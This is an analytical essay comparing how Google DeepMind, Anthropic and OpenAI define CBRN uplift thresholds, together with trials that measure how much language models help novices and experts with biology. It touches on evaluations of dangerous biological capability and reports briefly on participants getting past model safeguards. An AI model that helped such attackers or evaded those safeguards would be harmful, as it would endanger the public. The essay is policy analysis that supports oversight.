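Google DeepMind stopped describing weapons attackers by skill in February 2025, when it replaced the non-expert and the expert of its first framework with a "low-resourced actor". Version 3.0 of the framework, published on 22 September 2025, widened this to "low to medium resourced actors" and rewrote the rest of the threshold. A model now reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives these actors "uplift in reference scenarios" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios appear to be possible attacks that the company worked out in advance to judge what a model could contribute.

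### Easier or harder to reach

The table takes the threshold apart and gives the likely effect of each change if nothing else had changed.

| Part of the threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Effect on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "low-resourced" | "low to medium resourced" | easier to reach |
| Kind of help | with "dual-use scientific protocols" | any kind, but only in reference scenarios | easier for help outside the laboratory, harder for attacks Google DeepMind has not considered |
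| Amount of help | "significantly assist" | "uplift" | easier |
| Result | "substantial increase in ability" to cause the harm | "additional expected harm" | could go either way |
| Scale | "a mass casualty event" | "severe scale" | unclear, since neither has a figure |
| Baseline | no generative AI | no generative AI | none |

The table's row on expected harm is ambiguously worded, and it could outweigh the rows that suggest a lower bar. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the chance of one from 1% to 2% a year. The model adds 100 expected deaths a year. It reaches the threshold if "at severe scale" describes the attack, but falls well short if the phrase describes the added expected harm and severe means at least 1,000 deaths.

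The first reading sets no minimum increase, so even a rise from 1% to 1.01%, which would add one expected death a year, would count. Almost any useful model might then reach the threshold, which Google DeepMind can hardly have intended. The second reading needs a figure for "severe", and the company has not published one.

The switch to expected harm also makes the wider actor definition matter more than it would have under the old wording, because every medium-resourced group that might attempt an attack adds to the total.

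Google DeepMind's announcement suggests a higher threshold. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the critical threats that need "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". They were probably referring to the harm, since covering more attackers does not obviously make a definition sharper. They did not mention the addition of medium-resourced actors. Most of the announcement is about a new threshold for harmful manipulation and a broader approach to misaligned models.

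Version 3.0 has no change log and lists its two predecessors only by date. Google DeepMind added a log in version 3.1, but it describes only the changes in that version and gives just the dates of versions 1.0 to 3.0. Readers therefore have to compare the texts to find out when "low-resourced" became "low to medium resourced".

### What "resourced" leaves open

Resources could mean money, staff, equipment, time or training. Google DeepMind has not specified which of these it means, or how much of any of them makes an actor medium-resourced rather than low-resourced. Version 3.1's three-page glossary defines neither "resourced" nor "reference scenarios".

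Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind uses "well-resourced" for states and for non-state attackers such as organised hacking groups, so a medium-resourced actor presumably has fewer resources than these. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) does not define the term either, but it describes test questions that cover different "threat actor profiles, resource levels, equipment used, and harm intended". This suggests that the testers treat resources as separate from equipment, and perhaps from the kind of person involved.

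The upper limit on "medium-resourced" matters because Google DeepMind has no second CBRN threshold for stronger attackers. A model that helps a private group with a few million dollars and two hired biologists can reach the critical level if the group counts as medium-resourced. But if the group counts as well-resourced, a model that helps only that group doesn't reach any CBRN threshold, however dangerous the weapon. OpenAI would consider the same help under its Critical threshold, which covers experts.

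It is just as unclear at the lower end whether training counts as a resource. A postgraduate biologist may have no savings but years of laboratory experience. If training counts, she may be medium-resourced, and version 3.0 then clarifies that people like her are covered, which version 2.0 had left unclear. If it doesn't, both versions cover her. Either way, she now seems to be inside the definition, whereas she doesn't clearly fit OpenAI's "novice" or the science graduate in Anthropic's CBRN-3.

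### Gemini 3 Pro stays below the alert threshold

The results for Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, are better evidence than the wording of whether the threshold rose or fell. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold in August, under version 2.0. Google DeepMind now reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro, assessed under version 3.0, did not reach the alert threshold.

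Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well as earlier models on the published biology tests. It scored significantly better than they did on LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests that includes Cloning Scenarios, and on Cloning Scenarios it was notably ahead of Deep Think. SecureBio's test of virology troubleshooting showed no significant change. Google DeepMind had changed its method of assessment, and said that it now looked more directly at additional expected harm, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation", and that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

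So the alert threshold seems to have become harder to reach, even though the definition of the actor had widened. Outsiders cannot tell how much harder, because Google DeepMind has published neither the old threshold nor the new one and did not say whether Deep Think would have reached the new one.

The change is defensible. Deep Think had triggered an alert that, by the company's analysis, did not mean the CCL had been reached. Alert thresholds are supposed to trigger early, though, so this alone does not show that the old one was too low. But expected harm, unlike capability, mostly can't be measured. Google DeepMind called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". It based its scenarios on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement, and used the estimates mainly to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

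The change made little difference to the safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro. The company kept its CBRN mitigations as a precaution, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering user prompts. But it must assess a model more closely and prepare a response plan only if the model reaches an alert threshold, and below that the precautions are voluntary.

### The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro

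Google DeepMind asked the model open-ended questions in all four CBRN areas. The answers were generally accurate but offered little that was not already on the web, and they lacked the detail that low to medium resourced actors would need to act on them. Experts also tried to get help from the model at each stage of detailed scenarios, and compared the results with a summary of what the internet alone would provide. They found minimal uplift. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information in one place. The nuclear answers were accurate and usable, but they also contained little new information.

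Google DeepMind concluded that saving time was not enough to add expected harm at severe scale. Taken literally, a threshold of "additional expected harm" might cover saved time, since an attacker who works faster may be a little more likely to finish. Staff must therefore be applying some minimum that the threshold does not state. In the summary of results, the company wrote that the model generally failed to "significantly enhance the capabilities" of these actors. It had removed "significantly" and the reference to ability from the threshold two months earlier, but its assessors still seem to use both.

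Outside testers ran their own chemical and biological risk scenarios. They found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. This finding distinguishes users by skill, while the version 3.0 threshold distinguishes them by resources. Under the 2024 amateur level, only the less trained group would have mattered, so the finding would have been reassuring. Version 3.0 may well cover trained people with little money, and the testers found that the model might save trained people time. Google DeepMind treated the outside result as consistent with its own and did not discuss the difference between skill and resources.

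For radiological and nuclear risks, outside testers rated the potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. They too thought the answers were not complete or usable enough to provide significant uplift. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did limited extra testing on the final version.

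The report also uses a status that is not in the framework, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for models that the evidence does not show to be below a CCL. The company adds mitigations for these models accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the same kind of precaution earlier in the year, but Google DeepMind's label distinguishes it from a finding that the model has reached the CCL.

### Version 3.1 adds a tracked level

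Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, left the critical level unchanged and added a tracked capability level below it. A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if its help to the same actors, again judged in reference scenarios, creates a "material risk" of CBRN attacks whose harm could be "significant but not severe". In a note added to their announcement that day, Flynn and colleagues said the new level was meant to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Both levels define the actor identically and differ only in harm, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI also change the attacker between their two weapons thresholds.

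The tracked level describes a danger in its own right and brings obligations even if the model never advances beyond it, whereas an alert threshold signals that a model may be nearing the CCL.

| Step | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning tests | yes | yes |
| Alert threshold set below the level | no | yes |
| Safeguards, and an assessment of the remaining risk, before external release | yes | yes |
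| Approval by an internal governance body | yes | yes |
| Safety case | no | yes |
| Recommended security level | none | Security Level 2+ |
| Informing governments | no stated aim | an aim, if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

The company may skip the full capability assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance body would accept the risk even from a model that had reached one of the levels.

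In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, welcomed the tracked level and thought other companies should consider something similar. But the reviewer objected that the two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain where one ends and the other begins. The glossary describes tracked levels only as covering "significant but not severe levels of harm".

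The objection matters in practice because this line determines whether a model needs a safety case and whether its weights get the higher recommended security. A company that would rather not write a safety case could place a borderline scenario below the line, and outsiders would have no figure to cite in disputing that choice. OpenAI's framework at least puts figures on severe harm.

The reviewer slightly overstated how similar the levels are. The tracked level requires a "material risk" of attacks, which implies some minimum probability, while the critical level requires "additional expected harm" and has no stated minimum. On a literal reading, a model that made a severe attack very slightly more likely could reach the critical level without reaching the tracked one. The company presumably did not mean this, and could have clarified it with a sentence on how the two phrases relate.

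Version 3.1 also makes two smaller changes, one that appears to tighten the framework and one that may loosen it. Under version 3.0, the company would accept the risk from a model at the CCL "if, for example," its safeguards and security were adequate. Version 3.1 drops "for example", so the conditions read less like illustrations. It also allows the company to respond by "updating the alert threshold" when a model reaches that threshold but is still far from the CCL and poses an acceptable risk. The stated aim is to keep the safety buffer appropriate, but in such a case that probably means raising the threshold.

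### Security Level 2+

Version 3.1 also raised the recommended protection against theft at the CBRN critical level, from SL2 to what Google DeepMind calls Security Level 2+. The extra measures may include background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access, teams dedicated to insider risk, and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. The company also suggests a round-the-clock search for intruders and red-teaming that simulates well-resourced attackers.

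Google DeepMind's stated reasoning for the security level barely changed. The company still argued that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be a substantial theft threat "at the level of OC3 groups", RAND's name for the class of attackers that SL3 defends against. That argument supports stopping short of SL3, but it doesn't justify going above SL2, and if anything it weighs against spending more on defending against well-resourced thieves.

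The change log gives the purpose of the increase, protecting against "non-state actors and insider threats", but not the reason these had become a greater concern since September. Google DeepMind made the same increase for its cyberattack and manipulation thresholds, where it also kept the old reasoning. The increase therefore probably reflects a general view about theft rather than a new view of who would use a stolen model to make weapons. The increase makes sense because a thief with no interest in weapons could still sell or publish the weights.

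Anthropic had relaxed its requirements for protection against insiders eleven months earlier, in version 2.2 of its policy. The GovAI researcher considered Google DeepMind's stronger protection against insiders especially valuable. However, Google DeepMind only recommends this level of protection and can accept a lower one if it judges that adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

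### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Version 3.1 was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in late July 2026, and the company still used its tracked levels in October. The table gives the published CBRN results of the main models since Deep Think.

| Model | Results published | CBRN result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | alert threshold reached; the company later ruled out the CCL |
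| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | apparently below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | company could not rule out that the model was approaching the CCL, for biological information |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) described the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the card only briefly summarizes the frontier safety tests, in which the model reached no alert thresholds beyond those Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Gemini 3 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably below it too.

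Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon showed a "significant step up in capability" over previous Gemini models in its frontier safety areas, according to a company summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The company "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including CBRN uplift level 1 "for biological information risks". It describes the danger as informational help that could lead to severe harm.

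This wording is hard to place on the company's own scale. Being unable to rule out that a model is *approaching* a threshold is a weaker statement than being unable to rule out that it is *at* the threshold, which is the status defined in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The wording sounds more like an alert threshold, but the company also uses "cannot rule out" for the more serious case, and thezvi found the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". The finding is also narrower than the threshold, because it covers only biology, not the other three kinds of weapon.

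The passage thezvi quotes does not mention the CBRN tracked level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately. Because the actors are the same at both levels, a model close to the point of severe harm has presumably already passed the point of significant harm, if the two scales correspond as expected.

Google said it had added mitigations in response to Argon's new capabilities. According to thezvi, its protections include filtering the training data, classifiers that check requests, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and action against accounts that misuse it. He wanted more detail, which Google withheld to protect trade secrets. Google also limited Argon's release on 30 September to trusted cybersecurity partners. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* attributes this limit to the model's cyber capabilities,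 so the biological finding does not seem to have determined who could use the model first. Google planned to open access to paying customers soon afterwards.

The Argon report runs to 217 pages, against 25 for Gemini 3 Pro's. thezvi praised the length but was frustrated that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noted that all three companies increasingly run many tests and then form an overall judgement. In his view, this works in a company that has a strong safety culture and follows the spirit of its rules, but "utterly fails" in one that only wants to look safe. He thought the decisions so far had been reasonable. Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold leaves more to such judgement than most, because the company has not published what it means by medium resources, a reference scenario or severe harm.

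## What trials show about help to novices and experts

Anthropic and OpenAI define the attacker in their lower thresholds by the attacker's level of training. This makes sense if a model helps novices and experts differently. A direct test would give a model to some novices and some experts, withhold it from others in each group, and compare the gains. OpenAI ran such a study in 2024, but gave novices and experts different versions of the model. Most later studies involved only novices.

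### Two written exercises from early 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people. Half the novices and half the experts had only the internet, while the rest also had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

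| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50, with doctorates and laboratory experience | 50, with at least one university biology course |
| Model | a research version that answered dangerous questions | the standard version, which sometimes refused |
| Average gain in accuracy, on a 10-point scale | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness, on a 10-point scale | 0.82 | 0.41 |

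The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but the experts also had a more helpful version of the model, and some students lost time trying to get around their model's refusals. The difference could come from skill, from the model version or from both. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the company did not compare the groups. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

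None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The company noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. Walsh (2024) made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and questioned whether researchers should rely on significance alone. OpenAI also questioned this, because standard methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do much more harm.

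*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise from the same period in which 12 teams of three played non-state groups planning an attack. A typical team included a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Experts in biology and security then scored the written plans from 1 to 9.

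Teams with a model scored an average of 3.30 and teams without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). But there were too few teams to rule out a real effect. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better.

Three extra teams provide some evidence about skill. Two had little experience of either biology or language models, and they came last and third from last among all 15 teams despite having a model. The third, which was skilled with language models but had no background in biology, got the highest score, 5.24. That score may be inflated, because the team's plan skipped a review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed the biological part of the plan to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model.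 The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model, but no inexperienced team worked without one, so the exercise cannot show whether models helped beginners.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both studies measured only written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with practical work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.

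Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. The main outcome covered three of the five tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The group with AI access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

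Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. This made them close to OpenAI's "novice" and to the people in Anthropic's CBRN-3, though many had not yet finished the science degree that Anthropic gave as its example. The trial also compared AI help with using the internet without AI, which resembles the baselines that OpenAI and Google DeepMind use.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% interval where published |
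|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| All three core tasks, estimated by a later statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated by the same model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

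The trial found no benefit from the models on its main outcome. The model group's advantage in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059) but reached it among regular attenders (p = 0.025). The result for regular attenders is weaker evidence, because excluding dropouts can make the groups being compared less alike.

The last two rows come from an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after seeing that few people had finished. It combines results from all five tasks, which makes it more sensitive than a count of nine successes. It gives an 85.5% probability that models help with a typical task, but the interval includes no effect and some harm. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, including some in tasks they never finished.

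The trial is good evidence against a very large effect under these conditions. The researchers planned it assuming that 40.4% of people with models would complete the core tasks, and forecasters predicted 27%, but 5.2% did. Even if models multiplied the chance of success by 2.62, the top of the interval, a success rate of 6.6% would rise only to about 17%.

The trial cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if they tripled them. Active Site, the research organisation that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that a precise estimate would need a larger sample.

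How much a small increase matters depends on how many people try. If models raised completion by a factor of 1.32, about 87 of every 1,000 novices would finish the core tasks instead of 66. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether 21 extra people per 1,000 would be "significant" or "meaningful" help. Completing these tasks is also far from making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

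The trial also allows a rough check on the precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The results suggest that these models are less likely to help novices significantly than the companies may have feared, but do not rule out such help.

### Larger gains at the computer

Novices using models from the same period did much better on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

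The paper describes the novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy was 5% without models and 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high, which is still a large gain.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, which covers molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

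The comparison with experts has two weaknesses. The novices' scores on these four sets appear to come from only ten people, who each answered many questions. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The ten novices came from fields such as English and philosophy, not science, so they had less training than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's definition requires. If people like them can match specialists on written questions, a basic technical background may be too high a minimum for written work.

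Models working alone did better than novices using models on many of the tests. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not getting the most out of the tools.

Not every task showed a gain. On a long virology problem, people without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so access to a model may have helped less.

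The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an effect closer to the larger gains. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. This second finding does not necessarily contradict the Boston trial, where a few people in both groups succeeded. Showing that the model made the difference would require knowing how many novices would have succeeded without it.

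Hong and colleagues suggested several reasons why gains on written tests might shrink in the laboratory. Specialists write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In their trial, models often suggested the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than those without, but asked for the right materials about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows movements and healthy cells better than text.

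### Models against expert virologists

Companies and outside testers often compare a model with specialists, since this is faster than running a trial. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of questions. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, the best score more than quadrupled over the period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

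The experts' scores were low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with a later model, gives their accuracy as 21.1% on the text-only questions, which make up 107 of the test's 279. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist from the organisation behind the test explained that each correct answer represents the consensus of a few specialists. Individual experts were worse than expected at finding this consensus, and models were surprisingly good at it. A high score therefore shows that a model knows what virologists tend to agree on, not that it could do a virologist's job.

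AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models as better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. According to AISI, some of them had no doctorate but had equivalent professional experience, which could mean four or more years in biosecurity policy. The "experts" may therefore include people who know a lot about the danger but can't run an experiment.

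These comparisons suggest that models have knowledge that would be new to a novice. They are weaker evidence of how much an expert would gain, because that depends on whether the expert can use the model's better answers.

### Little evidence about experts

OpenAI's 2024 study is still one of the few controlled studies of experts. Much of the later evidence comes from Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards include tests of specialists planning with and without a model. No published trial seems to have measured how much models help experts with practical laboratory work.

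A trained biologist can ask better questions, reject bad advice and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues thought this might explain why the novices in their study gained little, while other researchers had reported successful collaborations between AI systems and scientists. If they are right, models could give dangerous help to experts before novices, and a threshold based only on novices would be reached too late. OpenAI's finding of a larger gain for experts is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the two groups used different model versions.

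Experts may instead benefit less than novices, because they already know much of what a model could tell them about existing weapons. In the Boston trial, the researchers found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the benefit for growing cells, but the trial could not settle the question because everyone in it was close to a beginner.

In a post published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explains why studies of experts are harder (METR, 2026). Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for a new design than for an established procedure. The research may also be dangerous and needs closer oversight. Companies therefore know least about the attackers in their upper thresholds, which cover the attacks they fear would kill the most people.

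Google DeepMind's definition, which uses resources instead of skill, has even less direct support. RAND gave its teams scenarios with different resources, but the scenarios also had different goals, so the effect of money can't be isolated. The other studies did not compare richer attackers with poorer ones.

### Recruits, attackers and new models

People who sign up for a study may differ from people who want to commit mass murder. The Boston participants worked four hours a day for hourly pay and a completion bonus, and they could not study the tasks at home. Two in five of the participants who had models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. A determined attacker might practise with the models for months, and Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold allowed for up to a year.

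Participants in the trial who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so determination may help less than expected. A real attacker would also have to find materials and a laboratory without attracting attention. It is therefore unclear whether such trials overstate or understate the danger.

Practical trials are slow compared with model releases. Four new frontier models appeared while the Boston trial was running, and the results came out six months after its last session. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. Righetti thought skilled staff were harder to find than money. He proposed running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to every model. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

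His proposal works only if a company can still strengthen a model's safeguards when a trial finds a problem, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

### Safeguards before conclusive results

Righetti, whose work helped to produce the trial's null result, still argued against waiting for better evidence before adding safeguards. He estimated that recent classifiers for weapons-related requests had taken teams of engineers months to build. A company that started only after a trial had found a serious risk would have to rush the work or delay a release. Companies that apply safeguards early can also learn from customers and block fewer legitimate scientific questions by mistake.

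This is a good argument for building safeguards early. It is a weaker argument for applying them to everyone, because mistaken refusals hinder researchers even if no attacker ever appears. Righetti separated the two decisions and suggested that companies decide in advance which results would make reliable safeguards necessary.

Zhang and colleagues went further, writing that developers must either show that their models do not make dangerous biology much easier or add substantially stronger protection. They reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a model would have had little reason to refuse many of its questions.

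### What the companies cited

None of the three companies appears to have cited these studies when it redefined its attacker in 2024 or 2025. The OpenAI and RAND studies were available by then, but the papers on the laboratory trial and the computer-based tasks did not come out until February 2026.

OpenAI published its own study six weeks after its first framework and described the study as a possible "tripwire" for deciding when a model needed further testing. The study was about how to apply the thresholds, not which attacker they should describe. In 2025 OpenAI removed the level for models that help experts with known threats, although its study had found the larger gain among experts answering questions about such threats. That gain was uncertain, and OpenAI did not discuss it as a reason for or against the change.

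Companies have used trials more often to assess particular models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind considered a laboratory trial, probably the Boston trial, when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the Boston trial and had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

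## Anthropic rewrites its upper threshold twice in 2026

CBRN-4, Anthropic's threshold for help to state weapons programs, lasted a little under eleven months. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it rewrote on 26 May. Two weeks later it announced Claude Mythos 5, which it believed could significantly help well-resourced attackers but placed below the revised threshold.

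### Three wordings

The table compares the CBRN-4 threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) with its two successors. The February text comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and the May text from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose change log lists no changes to this threshold since version 3.3.

| Variable | CBRN-4 (March 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
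|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| Help | "substantially uplift" the program's ability to develop weapons | "significantly help" the actor create or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
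| Weapon | any CBRN weapon, with novel design as one example of help | novel, chemical or biological | novel, chemical or biological |
| Scale of harm | none stated | potentially "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | potentially comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | the world of 2023, according to a footnote about the whole policy | none in the threshold | the best AI models of 2023 |

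Version 3.0 made the threshold easier to reach in some ways. The attacker no longer had to belong to a state, so a private group that employed scientists now clearly counted. Anthropic also dropped the old working definition, which required a model to raise junior biologists nearly to world-class level. Other changes made the threshold harder to reach. The possible damage now had to go far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas CBRN-4 had set no minimum. Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer counted.

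Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the lower threshold, which still described the attackers as science graduates. Its change log calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to an announcement, but does not mention either type of weapon. OpenAI, by contrast, explained why it stopped setting thresholds for them in 2025.

In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the scale of harm in the threshold but raised the amount of help. The footnote's example of a "well-resourced" attacker is a program with "millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. This is much like a moderately resourced team with expert backing, although "well-resourced" sounds stronger than "moderately resourced".

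The only reason Anthropic gave for the May revision, on its policy page and in the change log, was "to better track the threat model of concern". It did not say what the February wording had failed to track. By contrast, when it revised its threshold for automated AI research in July, it described the case that had caused confusion and said how it would decide that case. The weapons chapter of the Mythos 5 system card applies the new wording without comparing it with the old.

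The closest thing to a fuller reason may be in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the company assumes AI makes little difference to a well-resourced group that wants a known weapon, because the group could already make one, but could help the same group with a novel weapon. This explains why the upper threshold covers only novel weapons, but not why the help must take the form of replacing a specialist. thezvi rejects the assumption, arguing that making a weapon much easier to build matters even when the group could have built it anyway.

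### How the version 3.3 test works

The threshold and its four footnotes describe a comparison between two situations, which can be set out in steps.

1. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. Anthropic chose this example because it wanted teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".
2. In the first situation, the team has no AI better than the best models of 2023. It wants a novel weapon that could do at least about as much damage as COVID-19, and to get one it would have to recruit a world-leading specialist. Only a small number of people would do, and Anthropic suggests hundreds.
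3. In the second situation, the team has the new model. The question is whether it could complete the whole project, from design and validation to dissemination, without recruiting any of those specialists.
4. If it could, the model can functionally substitute for the missing expertise and has crossed the threshold.

The test is based on the scarcity of experts. If only a few hundred people can do a job, and most of them would refuse to help an attacker, few attackers will ever get help from one. A model that can do the same job can do it for every team with access. Anthropic gave a similar argument from numbers for its threshold on science graduates, but here it applies to teams that already have money and training.

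Like CBRN-4's working definition, version 3.3 uses a team with recent doctorates as its example. But the model now has to replace one specialist instead of improving the whole team's abilities, which is probably easier.

The baseline is fixed, as in OpenAI's framework, so Anthropic cannot clear a new model by showing that it adds little to last year's.

The test leaves out attackers who already have a specialist. Suppose a state program with several leading experts has a 10% chance of success, and a model raises it to 30% (both figures are invented). Under the February wording, that would probably have counted as significant help. Under the May wording it does not count, however large the increase, because the model has not stood in for an expert the program lacked. thezvi called the replacement of scarce experts a "reasonable primary threat model" but worried about a threshold that covers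 only that path.

Anthropic also doesn't say how likely the team must be to succeed. A team that "could" finish the project might have a 5% or a 90% chance of doing so, and a model might pass at one figure and fail at the other.

### Mythos Preview under the February wording

Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, so CBRN-4 still applied to that model. Anthropic evidently did not conclude that Opus 4.6 needed ASL-4, because it still described its security as ASL-3 in June.

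Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. A companion summary, *CB Threat Models*, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for non-novel weapons, but not CB-2, the one for novel weapons. In a planning trial, none of the participants, who were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons, produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly dependent on the model's help and credible to carry out.

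The summary attributes the CB-2 finding to several weaknesses in Mythos Preview. The model favoured complicated designs over practical ones, struggled with anything that called for a novel approach, and was too poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones "to substitute for domain expertise".

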